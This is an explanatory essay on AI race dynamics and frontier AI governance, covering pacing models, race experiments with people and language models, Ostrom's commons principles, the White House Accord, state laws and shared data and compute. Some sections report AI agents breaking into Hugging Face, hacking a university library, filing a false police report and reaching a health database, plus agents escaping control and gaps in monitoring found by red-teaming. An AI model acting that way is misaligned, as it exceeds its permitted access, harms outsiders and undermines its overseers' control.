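| Above 4% | Pacing, while a rule of always racing no longer holds |

The lower cutoff, 2%, is also the hazard at which pacing becomes more valuable than racing. A firm that breaks away and races forever can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both firms raced. Below 2%, that is more than it would get from pacing, so no agreement to pace forever will last. Above 2%, a firm gains nothing by breaking away if its rival responds by racing too, because the firm cannot increase its lead.

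The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that never slows down. The leader's profits grow by 8% − 4% = 4% a year if it keeps racing, and by 4% − 4% = 0% if it slows to the speed of safety. Slowing alone lowers its growth by 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for each firm if both slow down. The leader will slow down only to avoid a hazard above 4%, and only until its rival catches up.

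Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, and all would do better if everyone held back. In this example, the second condition fails when the hazard is below 2%, because the firms themselves prefer to race. The first fails between 2% and 4%, because a firm does better by pacing with a rival that will pace as long as it does. In that range, the firms are in something like an assurance game, and may race only because neither trusts the other to slow down. The right description of the race therefore depends on the hazard, which nobody can measure well.

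Firms may also start with models already beyond the safety threshold. Pausing then reduces the danger only gradually, because those models remain in use while safety work catches up. At a hazard of 3%, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause together if catching up took less than about 2.6 years, but would keep racing if it took longer. At 5%, they would pause for up to about 5.9 years. Delaying pacing can therefore make it impossible later.

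Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4% and 0.8%. But if the hazard starts near zero and rises steadily with the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. The firms then move past the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time. With that kind of hazard, patient firms are more likely to pace because they care more about the dangerous later years.

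### When one firm races in secret

A firm may stop pacing without its rival noticing. In another version of the model, a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and danger only when the firm releases it.

Suppose the hazard is 3% and one firm starts racing in secret. After its first new release, the firm's profits grow by 8% − 2% = 6% a year while its rival is still pacing. Once the rival has reacted and its own faster progress reaches the market, the growth falls to 4%. With a hidden period of *L* years, cheating is worth

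(1 − e^(−0.07*L*)) / 0.07 + e^(−0.07*L*) / 0.09.

The first term is the value of profits before the rival's response takes effect, and the second is their value afterwards. The 0.07 is the 10% discount rate plus the 3% hazard rate minus 6% growth, and the 0.09 is the same calculation with 4% growth. Cheating is worth more than the 12.5 from pacing when *L* is longer than about 8.2 years.

| Hazard | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
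|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 2.1% | 0.6 years |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8.2 years |
| 4% or more | Any length |

These periods are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If growth, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the 8.2 years would become about ten months. Secrecy matters most just above the lower cutoff, where the firms gain little from pacing and even a small advantage from cheating can outweigh that gain. Racing remains a possible outcome at every hazard level in this version, because a firm that slows down while its rival races does nothing to reduce the danger.

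Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information increases the danger, but teams in their model cannot react to one another after choosing how careful to be. Information can deter cheating only if rivals receive it in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that an AI system is harmless until its release, although someone could steal it or it could escape its developer's control before then.

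### What the firms' profits leave out

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. At a hazard of 1.5%, both would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 14%. People outside the firms might be willing to give up some economic growth to avoid that risk. Making the firms pay compensation after a disaster would hardly change their choice, since the disaster already costs them all their future profits. A charge or penalty for passing the threshold could change it, because the firms would pay while they still had profits to lose.

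Both firms in the model also know the hazard and the threshold, whereas real developers disagree about both. If one firm thinks the hazard is 1% and its rival thinks it is 5%, the first will want to race even though the second wants to pace. With five developers, just one that doubts the danger could restart the race. The firms in the model also cannot speed up safety research, though real developers do much of that research themselves.

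### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing companies online. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

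| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner, or each tied player, risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the session.

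In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the prize and could expect about 99, even at a maximum risk of 90%, while the other would get 8.6. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

The researchers registered two main predictions before running the experiment, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% sessions later, and the paper contradicts itself about whether people took more or fewer risks in them.

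The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by members of 172 pairs. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that developers in a race respond to one another, but it does not establish a cause, because the researchers had not planned the test and did not control what the rivals chose.

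The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the two most detailed analyses, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The simpler analyses showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Players who choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits.

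Players in the experiment who chose Unsafe also risked only their own earnings and could not harm their rival, so the participants had no shared safety to protect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people compete for a large prize than about whether they would hold back to avoid a common disaster.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play a version of the race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

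Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the people, but every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. That model chose Unsafe almost every time when maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People's choices changed much less with the risk.

Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one made it choose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents decide the pace of development, the wording of the agents' instructions could therefore matter more than the danger.

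It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The study's main test of understanding covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models would probably do better, but the study does not show that the seven chose their moves by weighing the payoffs.

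### Competition as selection

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives a reason to expect restraint to fail even among people who value it. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Other farms then switch theirs off too, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

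This is the same problem as Hardin's pasture, but Alexander adds selection to it. Owners who keep their filters on out of principle earn less than their neighbours, who can use the extra money to expand and drive them out. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on safety may lose customers, investors and engineers to faster rivals until only the less careful companies remain. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that even slight unselfishness can sustain cooperation, but unselfish owners cannot protect the lake for long if their restraint puts them out of business.

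Alexander thinks the best hope is a superintelligent AI that protects human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition. His conclusion is much the same as Hobbes's, with a machine as the sovereign, and it raises the same problem of who restrains the sovereign.

Sustrik (2018), in *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, replies that Ostrom's cases make such traps look much less mysterious. The West Basin settlement cost $2.50 a year per acre-foot of water rights, spread over 50 years. Sustrik compares it to building a dam, as an expensive project, but one that mostly needs lawyers and accountants.

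Sustrik also quotes an example in which restraint survived widespread cheating. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly cut wood from the commons, and almost everyone knew it. Yet people took only what they desperately needed. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and believed the trouble would pass. In Alexander's lake, one farm's cheating spreads until everyone cheats without limit, but the villagers could distinguish people who cheated out of desperation from those who cheated out of greed.

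People can also start cooperating after years of mistrust. Along the Gal Oya irrigation canals in Sri Lanka, farmers upstream were mostly Sinhalese and those downstream mostly Tamil. Few farmers cooperated, and many local officials were corrupt. A project trained organisers for six weeks, most of them college graduates from farming families, and sent them in. They helped the farmers make their own plans and deal with the irrigation department, and cooperation improved.

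These cases show that people can escape such traps, but none of them involved the kind of selection Alexander fears most. Hawthorne saved money by refusing to join the West Basin agreement, but it could not use that money to take over its neighbours' wells. Villagers in Yamanaka were not driven out if a neighbour cut more wood. AI developers compete much more directly, so Ostrom's cases are better evidence that rivals can write and enforce rules than that a company can survive until those rules exist.

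### Selection between groups

Selection can also favour restraint if careful groups do better than careless ones. Harré (2025) analyses this in *From Firms to Computation* using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that separates competition between groups from competition within them.

Suppose two groups of AI companies each have combined sales of 10. Careful companies account for 8 of the 10 in the first group and 2 in the second. Customers trust the first group more, so all its companies grow faster, but within each group the careless companies grow slightly faster than the careful ones.

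| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies' sales at first | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Growth of careful companies | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | – |
| Growth of careless companies | 2.6 times | 1.4 times | – |
| Careful companies' sales later | 19.2 of 24.4 (79%) | 2.4 of 13.6 (18%) | 21.6 of 38 (57%) |

Careful companies' share falls within both groups but rises overall. In the Price equation, competition between the groups contributes +0.162 and competition within them contributes −0.032, for a total of 0.130. Dividing this total by the average growth factor of 1.9 gives the overall rise of about 7 percentage points.

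The gain is temporary if nothing else changes, because careless companies will eventually take over each group. Harré treats Ostrom's design principles as ways to remove those companies' advantage inside the group. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating takes a year off a suspect's sentence, but the penalty rises with each breach. If the penalty is 0.4 years times the number of breaches so far, cheating shortens the sentence by 0.6 years the first time and 0.2 the second, but lengthens it by 0.2 the third. A rising penalty would work badly in a race that a developer can win with its first breach. Such a race would need a heavy penalty from the start.

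In Harré's model, sets of rules also compete. A set spreads if the organisations that use it perform well enough to cover the cost of monitoring and enforcement. But an organisation can perform well while harming outsiders, so this competition may favour lenient rules that are cheap to monitor and enforce over rules that protect the public.

Competition can favor AI companies with better rules only if people survive the failures that expose bad ones. Harré notes that rules for automated trading changed faster after major market disruptions, when firms and exchanges could see what had gone wrong. AI companies could likewise learn from a stolen model or an agent that damages a customer's files, and companies with better rules might then win business from careless ones. An AI catastrophe would give careful companies no advantage if it destroyed them along with the careless company that caused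 it.

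## Rules, monitoring and penalties for frontier AI developers

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms can hold back only if each would notice in time that the other had stopped holding back. Real developers had a few ways of checking on one another by December 2026, but no rule limited how fast all of them could go. They worked under their own safety policies, a voluntary accord with the White House, a few state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

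### Who writes the rules

AI companies wrote the first of these rules themselves. Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. These policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model with those abilities will need. Each company judges whether it has met its own standard and can rewrite its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles an assurance game, in which each player cooperates only if it expects the others to.

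Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes recommended practices and helps its members share information about threats, but it cannot fine a member or stop a release.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

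California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives company safety policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish and follow them. Because developers still write their own policies, the law also gives them a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission can demand information from these companies and fine them. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to comply, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

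### Ostrom's checklist

Here is how these arrangements, taken together, measure up to Ostrom's eight principles.

| Principle | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly met | California and the EU use different thresholds, and the Accord covers only its signatories |
| Rules that fit | Partly met | The main duties fall on the largest developers, but laws change much more slowly than models |
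| Collective choice | Met for developers | Companies write their own policies and had a say in the code and the Accord |
| Monitoring | Partly met | Outsiders test some models, mostly with the developer's permission |
| Graduated sanctions | Partly met | New York's fines rise for repeat offences, but the Accord has no penalties |
| Conflict resolution | Missing | Courts are slow, and developers have no forum for disputes with one another |
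| Recognition | Partly met | The latest bills in Congress would keep stronger state laws, which the White House has opposed |
| Nested enterprises | Partly met | The EU links national and European bodies, but the United States has nothing similar |

Ostrom's collective-choice principle is largely unmet if it covers everyone with a stake, as Stern proposed for global problems. The villagers Ostrom studied suffered from their own bad rules, which gave them a reason to write good ones. Most of the people an AI accident could harm do not work for a developer.

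### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses a large-scale risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold and just above the EU's. After a third year, an equally dangerous model would fall below both.

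The Accord avoids this problem by naming companies, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. When everyone's safety depends on the least careful party, the companies that stay out may matter more than those that join. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argues that only a law can require all companies to have them.

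### Auditors and evaluators

In December, the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

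The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm could gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is fair.

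Outside evaluators can find problems when a developer gives them access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Its October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described several gaps, including a category of training that nobody was monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that training. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to run the tests, and a company with worse problems could have refused.

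In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face days later.

The federal government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the framework is confidential. Keeping some test results secret is reasonable because they might help an attacker, but secrecy also stops developers from learning whether their rivals are showing restraint. Pumpers in West Basin, by contrast, could see how much water all the others took.

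### What a breach costs

| Arrangement | Largest penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state attorney general, through the courts |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is larger | The European Commission |

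In Ostrom's enforcement model, a fine deters cheating only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $50 billion can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if discovery were certain. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion, which would deter it if the chance of a fine were above one in three. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how readily it will do so.

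Fines as low as Castellón's might still work among AI developers if the fines reassured each company that its rivals were not getting away with cheating, but they would not work if a single breach could determine which company won the race.

The law's definition of a breach matters as much as the fine. As passed in 2025, SB 53 required developers to report losing control of a model if this caused death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody did not meet that test, though developers also had to report a model that deceived them in ways that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

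### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known flaws, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. If a court agrees, a company's published promises will be enforceable through consumer law, regardless of the Accord's terms.

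The case also shows how hard it is to learn what happened. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

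OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too, so the complaint about being singled out has some merit. If one developer is penalized for something several have done, the others may disclose less. But prosecutors have to bring a first case against someone, and the other developers may also become more careful.

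The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court allowed the state to count misleading materials individually and upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of a medical implant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order could matter more than the fines.

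Penalties after harm work best when the harm is moderate, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI was still in business when it was sued. Even so, the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, during which developers will release several generations of models.

Private groups can also sue under the same unfair competition law, but they must show that they lost money or property themselves, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. Their complaint describes agents that tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The four non-profits want court orders instead of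 money.

### Washington and the states

The suit went ahead although federal officials had chosen another approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the Accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. One of the main advantages of having several authorities is that an American state can act when the federal government does not.

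That independence has been under threat. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Companies complain that they cannot follow 50 sets of rules. State governments do not always recognise the authority of local governments either. SB 53 forbids California's cities and counties to make their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

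By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ in who tests the models and what the government may require:

- The **SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.
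- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before each release, based on tests by independent organisations.
- The **FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act does the most to address the pace of AI development. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that released a stronger model every three months would release six in that time. Congress would also have to pass the bill first. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

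### Proposals to slow down

Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from AI company employees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed plan, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

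Such a wait slows a company by a larger proportion when it is developing models faster. If each new model takes 180 days to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days cuts the company's speed to 67–75% of what it would be without the wait. If AI assistance shortens the work to 60 days, the same wait cuts it to 40–50%. The reduction would be smaller if the company kept working with its older models during the wait.

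David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Compliance can be a bigger burden for small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of sales at a company with annual sales of $20 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million.

Supporters can reply that the rules need not apply to small companies. California exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. The original FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The waiting period would also burden the leading company most and give the others time to catch up. And a rule can be good even if it serves a company's interests. DuPont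 stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits protected the ozone layer.

There is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which large developers make the rules too weak. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November plan asks for more than the draft did, at least as Hashim describes it. The difference between these two documents, a month apart, is a reason to judge company proposals by their legal text.

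In a September letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set the standards rather than the companies. That would reduce one kind of capture, though officials would still depend on developers for much of their information.

### When competition law gets in the way

Even if most developers would rather slow down together, agreeing to do so could break competition law. The law treats an agreement among rivals to produce less as a serious offence because cartels raise prices in the same way. In the 1950s, the US Justice Department prosecuted fishing unions for limits that might have protected the fish.

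| What developers do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Lawful |
| Rivals share information about threats or agree on safety tests | Usually lawful, if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for a slowdown | Lawful |
| Rivals obey a law that requires a slowdown | Lawful |
| Rivals agree among themselves to delay models or limit training | High risk of being illegal |

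Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court held that rivals could not justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers that agreed to a short delay for safety testing could try to distinguish it from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a large risk. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit pay three times the damages, and executives can go to prison for fixing prices or output.

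Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because companies have also used them to avoid making their products safer. In 1969, American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

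Even a public offer to slow down if others do may count as an invitation to collude, although people in an assurance game need such conditional promises. White House encouragement does not remove this legal risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The Accord's signatories therefore face much less legal risk in discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities than in discussing when to release it.

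The safest route is a law, which the July letter and Amodei's plan ask the government to work towards. The Defense Production Act may offer a quicker one. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among rivals for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. No court has decided whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI development.

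### One system or many bodies

Europe comes closest to a polycentric system, if the test is whether its authorities take one another into account and can settle their conflicts. Decker argues in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* that the European AI Board, where representatives of the member states meet, is a polycentric body inside a larger system with several levels. Decker bases this argument on a preliminary map of the bodies involved. It also fits frontier models less well than other kinds of AI, because the European Commission alone enforces the rules for the most capable models. For those models, the EU relies mainly on hierarchical governance, with a code that the companies helped to shape.

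American authorities take some account of one another's rules. New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to bring it closer to California's SB 53, which lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Courts can settle disputes between a state and the federal government. But a developer may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the European Commission within as little as two days, and no common office combines the reports. The Accord has no provision for what happens if an auditor finds a breach of state law. The United States therefore has some parts of a polycentric system, but American and European arrangements mostly operate separately.

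People elsewhere have even less protection. The non-profit groups say in their complaint that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The patients in the database had no part in California's law, the White House Accord or the EU's code, and none of these arrangements gives Australia's government the right to inspect the company that built the agents.

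## Data, computing power and models held in common

Laws and audits are meant to limit the danger from companies that own their data, chips and models. Some communities and researchers want to own these things jointly instead, so that a hospital or a small language community does not have to depend on a few companies. Their plans draw on Ostrom's work, but people can copy data and trained models, unlike pastures.

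### Why things that people can copy still need rules

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. Copying weights or a dataset leaves the original unchanged, so both look more like public goods than common-pool resources.

In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) examined the same problem in scholarly publishing. They distinguished ideas, which any number of people can use at once, from the artifacts that carry them, such as books and computer files, and the facilities that store the artifacts. They counted libraries as common-pool resources. A library decays unless someone pays for its upkeep, and it needs rules about who may borrow what and for how long.

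A dataset for training AI needs similar care. Someone has to pay for the servers, remove errors and duplicates, record where each item came from and handle requests from people who want their data removed. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $83 million for shared research data infrastructure, according to CHTC (2026), a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin.

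Copying can degrade a shared resource. AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. If a developer trains a model on those questions, it scores well without being more capable, and the benchmark becomes less useful to everyone. Someone then has to write new questions, and each developer would rather leave that to the others. Hess and Ostrom point out that people can also free ride on the work of writing and enforcing rules.

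Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* accepts some of these parallels but argues that knowledge commons differ fundamentally from traditional ones. A pasture needs rules that limit grazing, whereas a dataset mostly needs contributions, and too many limits on its use can make it worthless. The legal scholar Michael Heller uses the term "anticommons" for a resource that goes to waste because too many people can block its use. If a project needs permission from 1,000 people and each is 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is only about 37%. The project could leave out the data of anyone who refused, but it would still have to find and ask all 1,000.

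### Five layers and eight principles

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts shared AI resources into five layers.

| Layer | What is scarce | Example of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Curation, consent and records of origin | Data trusts and cooperatives |
| Computing power | Chips and time on them | Public computing programmes |
| Models | Documentation and a say over release | Jointly built models |
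| Knowledge and evaluation | Upkeep of benchmarks and software | Open-source projects |
| Energy | Electricity and cooling water | Energy cooperatives |

Garrido-Merchán rates, on a four-point scale, how well existing institutions apply each of Ostrom's eight design principles to each of the five layers. In these ratings, data is the most evenly developed layer and energy is the weakest. Monitoring is strong for computing power and models, partly because chips are easy to count. Graduated sanctions are the weakest principle, because most of these institutions can punish a member only by expulsion.

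The ratings are one author's reading of published studies, and Garrido-Merchán calls them "a map, not a measurement". They are a reasonable guide to where institutions exist but not to how well those institutions work. Some examples also fit the idea of a commons poorly. One energy example is a system Google designed for its own data centres to move flexible computing jobs to hours when the electricity grid is cleaner, which is a company policy rather than a commons.

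Garrido-Merchán also argues that institutions last longer if they cover several layers. A cooperative that owns data but no chips, for instance, has to rent computing power from a company that may set the terms. The claim is plausible, but Garrido-Merchán does not compare how long different institutions survived, and most of the paper's examples are too recent for such a comparison.

### Three shared resources in practice

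Data held in common has two main legal forms. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee who must by law act in their interest. In a data cooperative, as in a credit union, members vote on the rules and share the returns. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, does much the same job as a data trust, though it is not formally either one.

| | Te Hiku Media | National AI Research Resource | BigScience |
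|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared resource** | Recordings of Māori speech | Computing power for research and teaching | The language model BLOOM |
| **Who may join** | Māori speakers | People at eligible organisations in the United States | Researchers who volunteered |
| **Who decides** | The broadcaster, which belongs to five Māori tribes | Reviewers and a committee that includes every provider | Working groups of participants |
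| **What members contribute** | Their voices | Open results and progress reports | Labour, data and expertise |
| **How it handles breaches** | A licence, with courts as a last resort | No published scale of penalties | A licence, with courts as a last resort |

Te Hiku Media wanted software that could transcribe Māori, an endangered language. Kostakis and Tympas (2025) report in *AI as commons* that Te Hiku collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in 10 days. It then bought its own chips at half price and trained a model on them with open-source tools. Outsiders may use the data only under a licence intended to prevent uses that harm the community.

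The licence protects those recordings but not the language. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained partly on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku Media objected, but its licence did not cover audio that other people had put online.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lends computing power to American researchers and teachers. NSF leads it with other federal agencies and private companies. It started as a pilot in January 2024, and Government Executive (2026) reports that it was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had served about 900 research teams and educators by September.

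According to Michael and Middelkoop (2025) in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, researchers apply for a share of the resources with a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less than the researchers requested. Projects last up to 12 months, and researchers have to publish their results. NAIRR does not pay for the research itself, so the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to bring their own funding.

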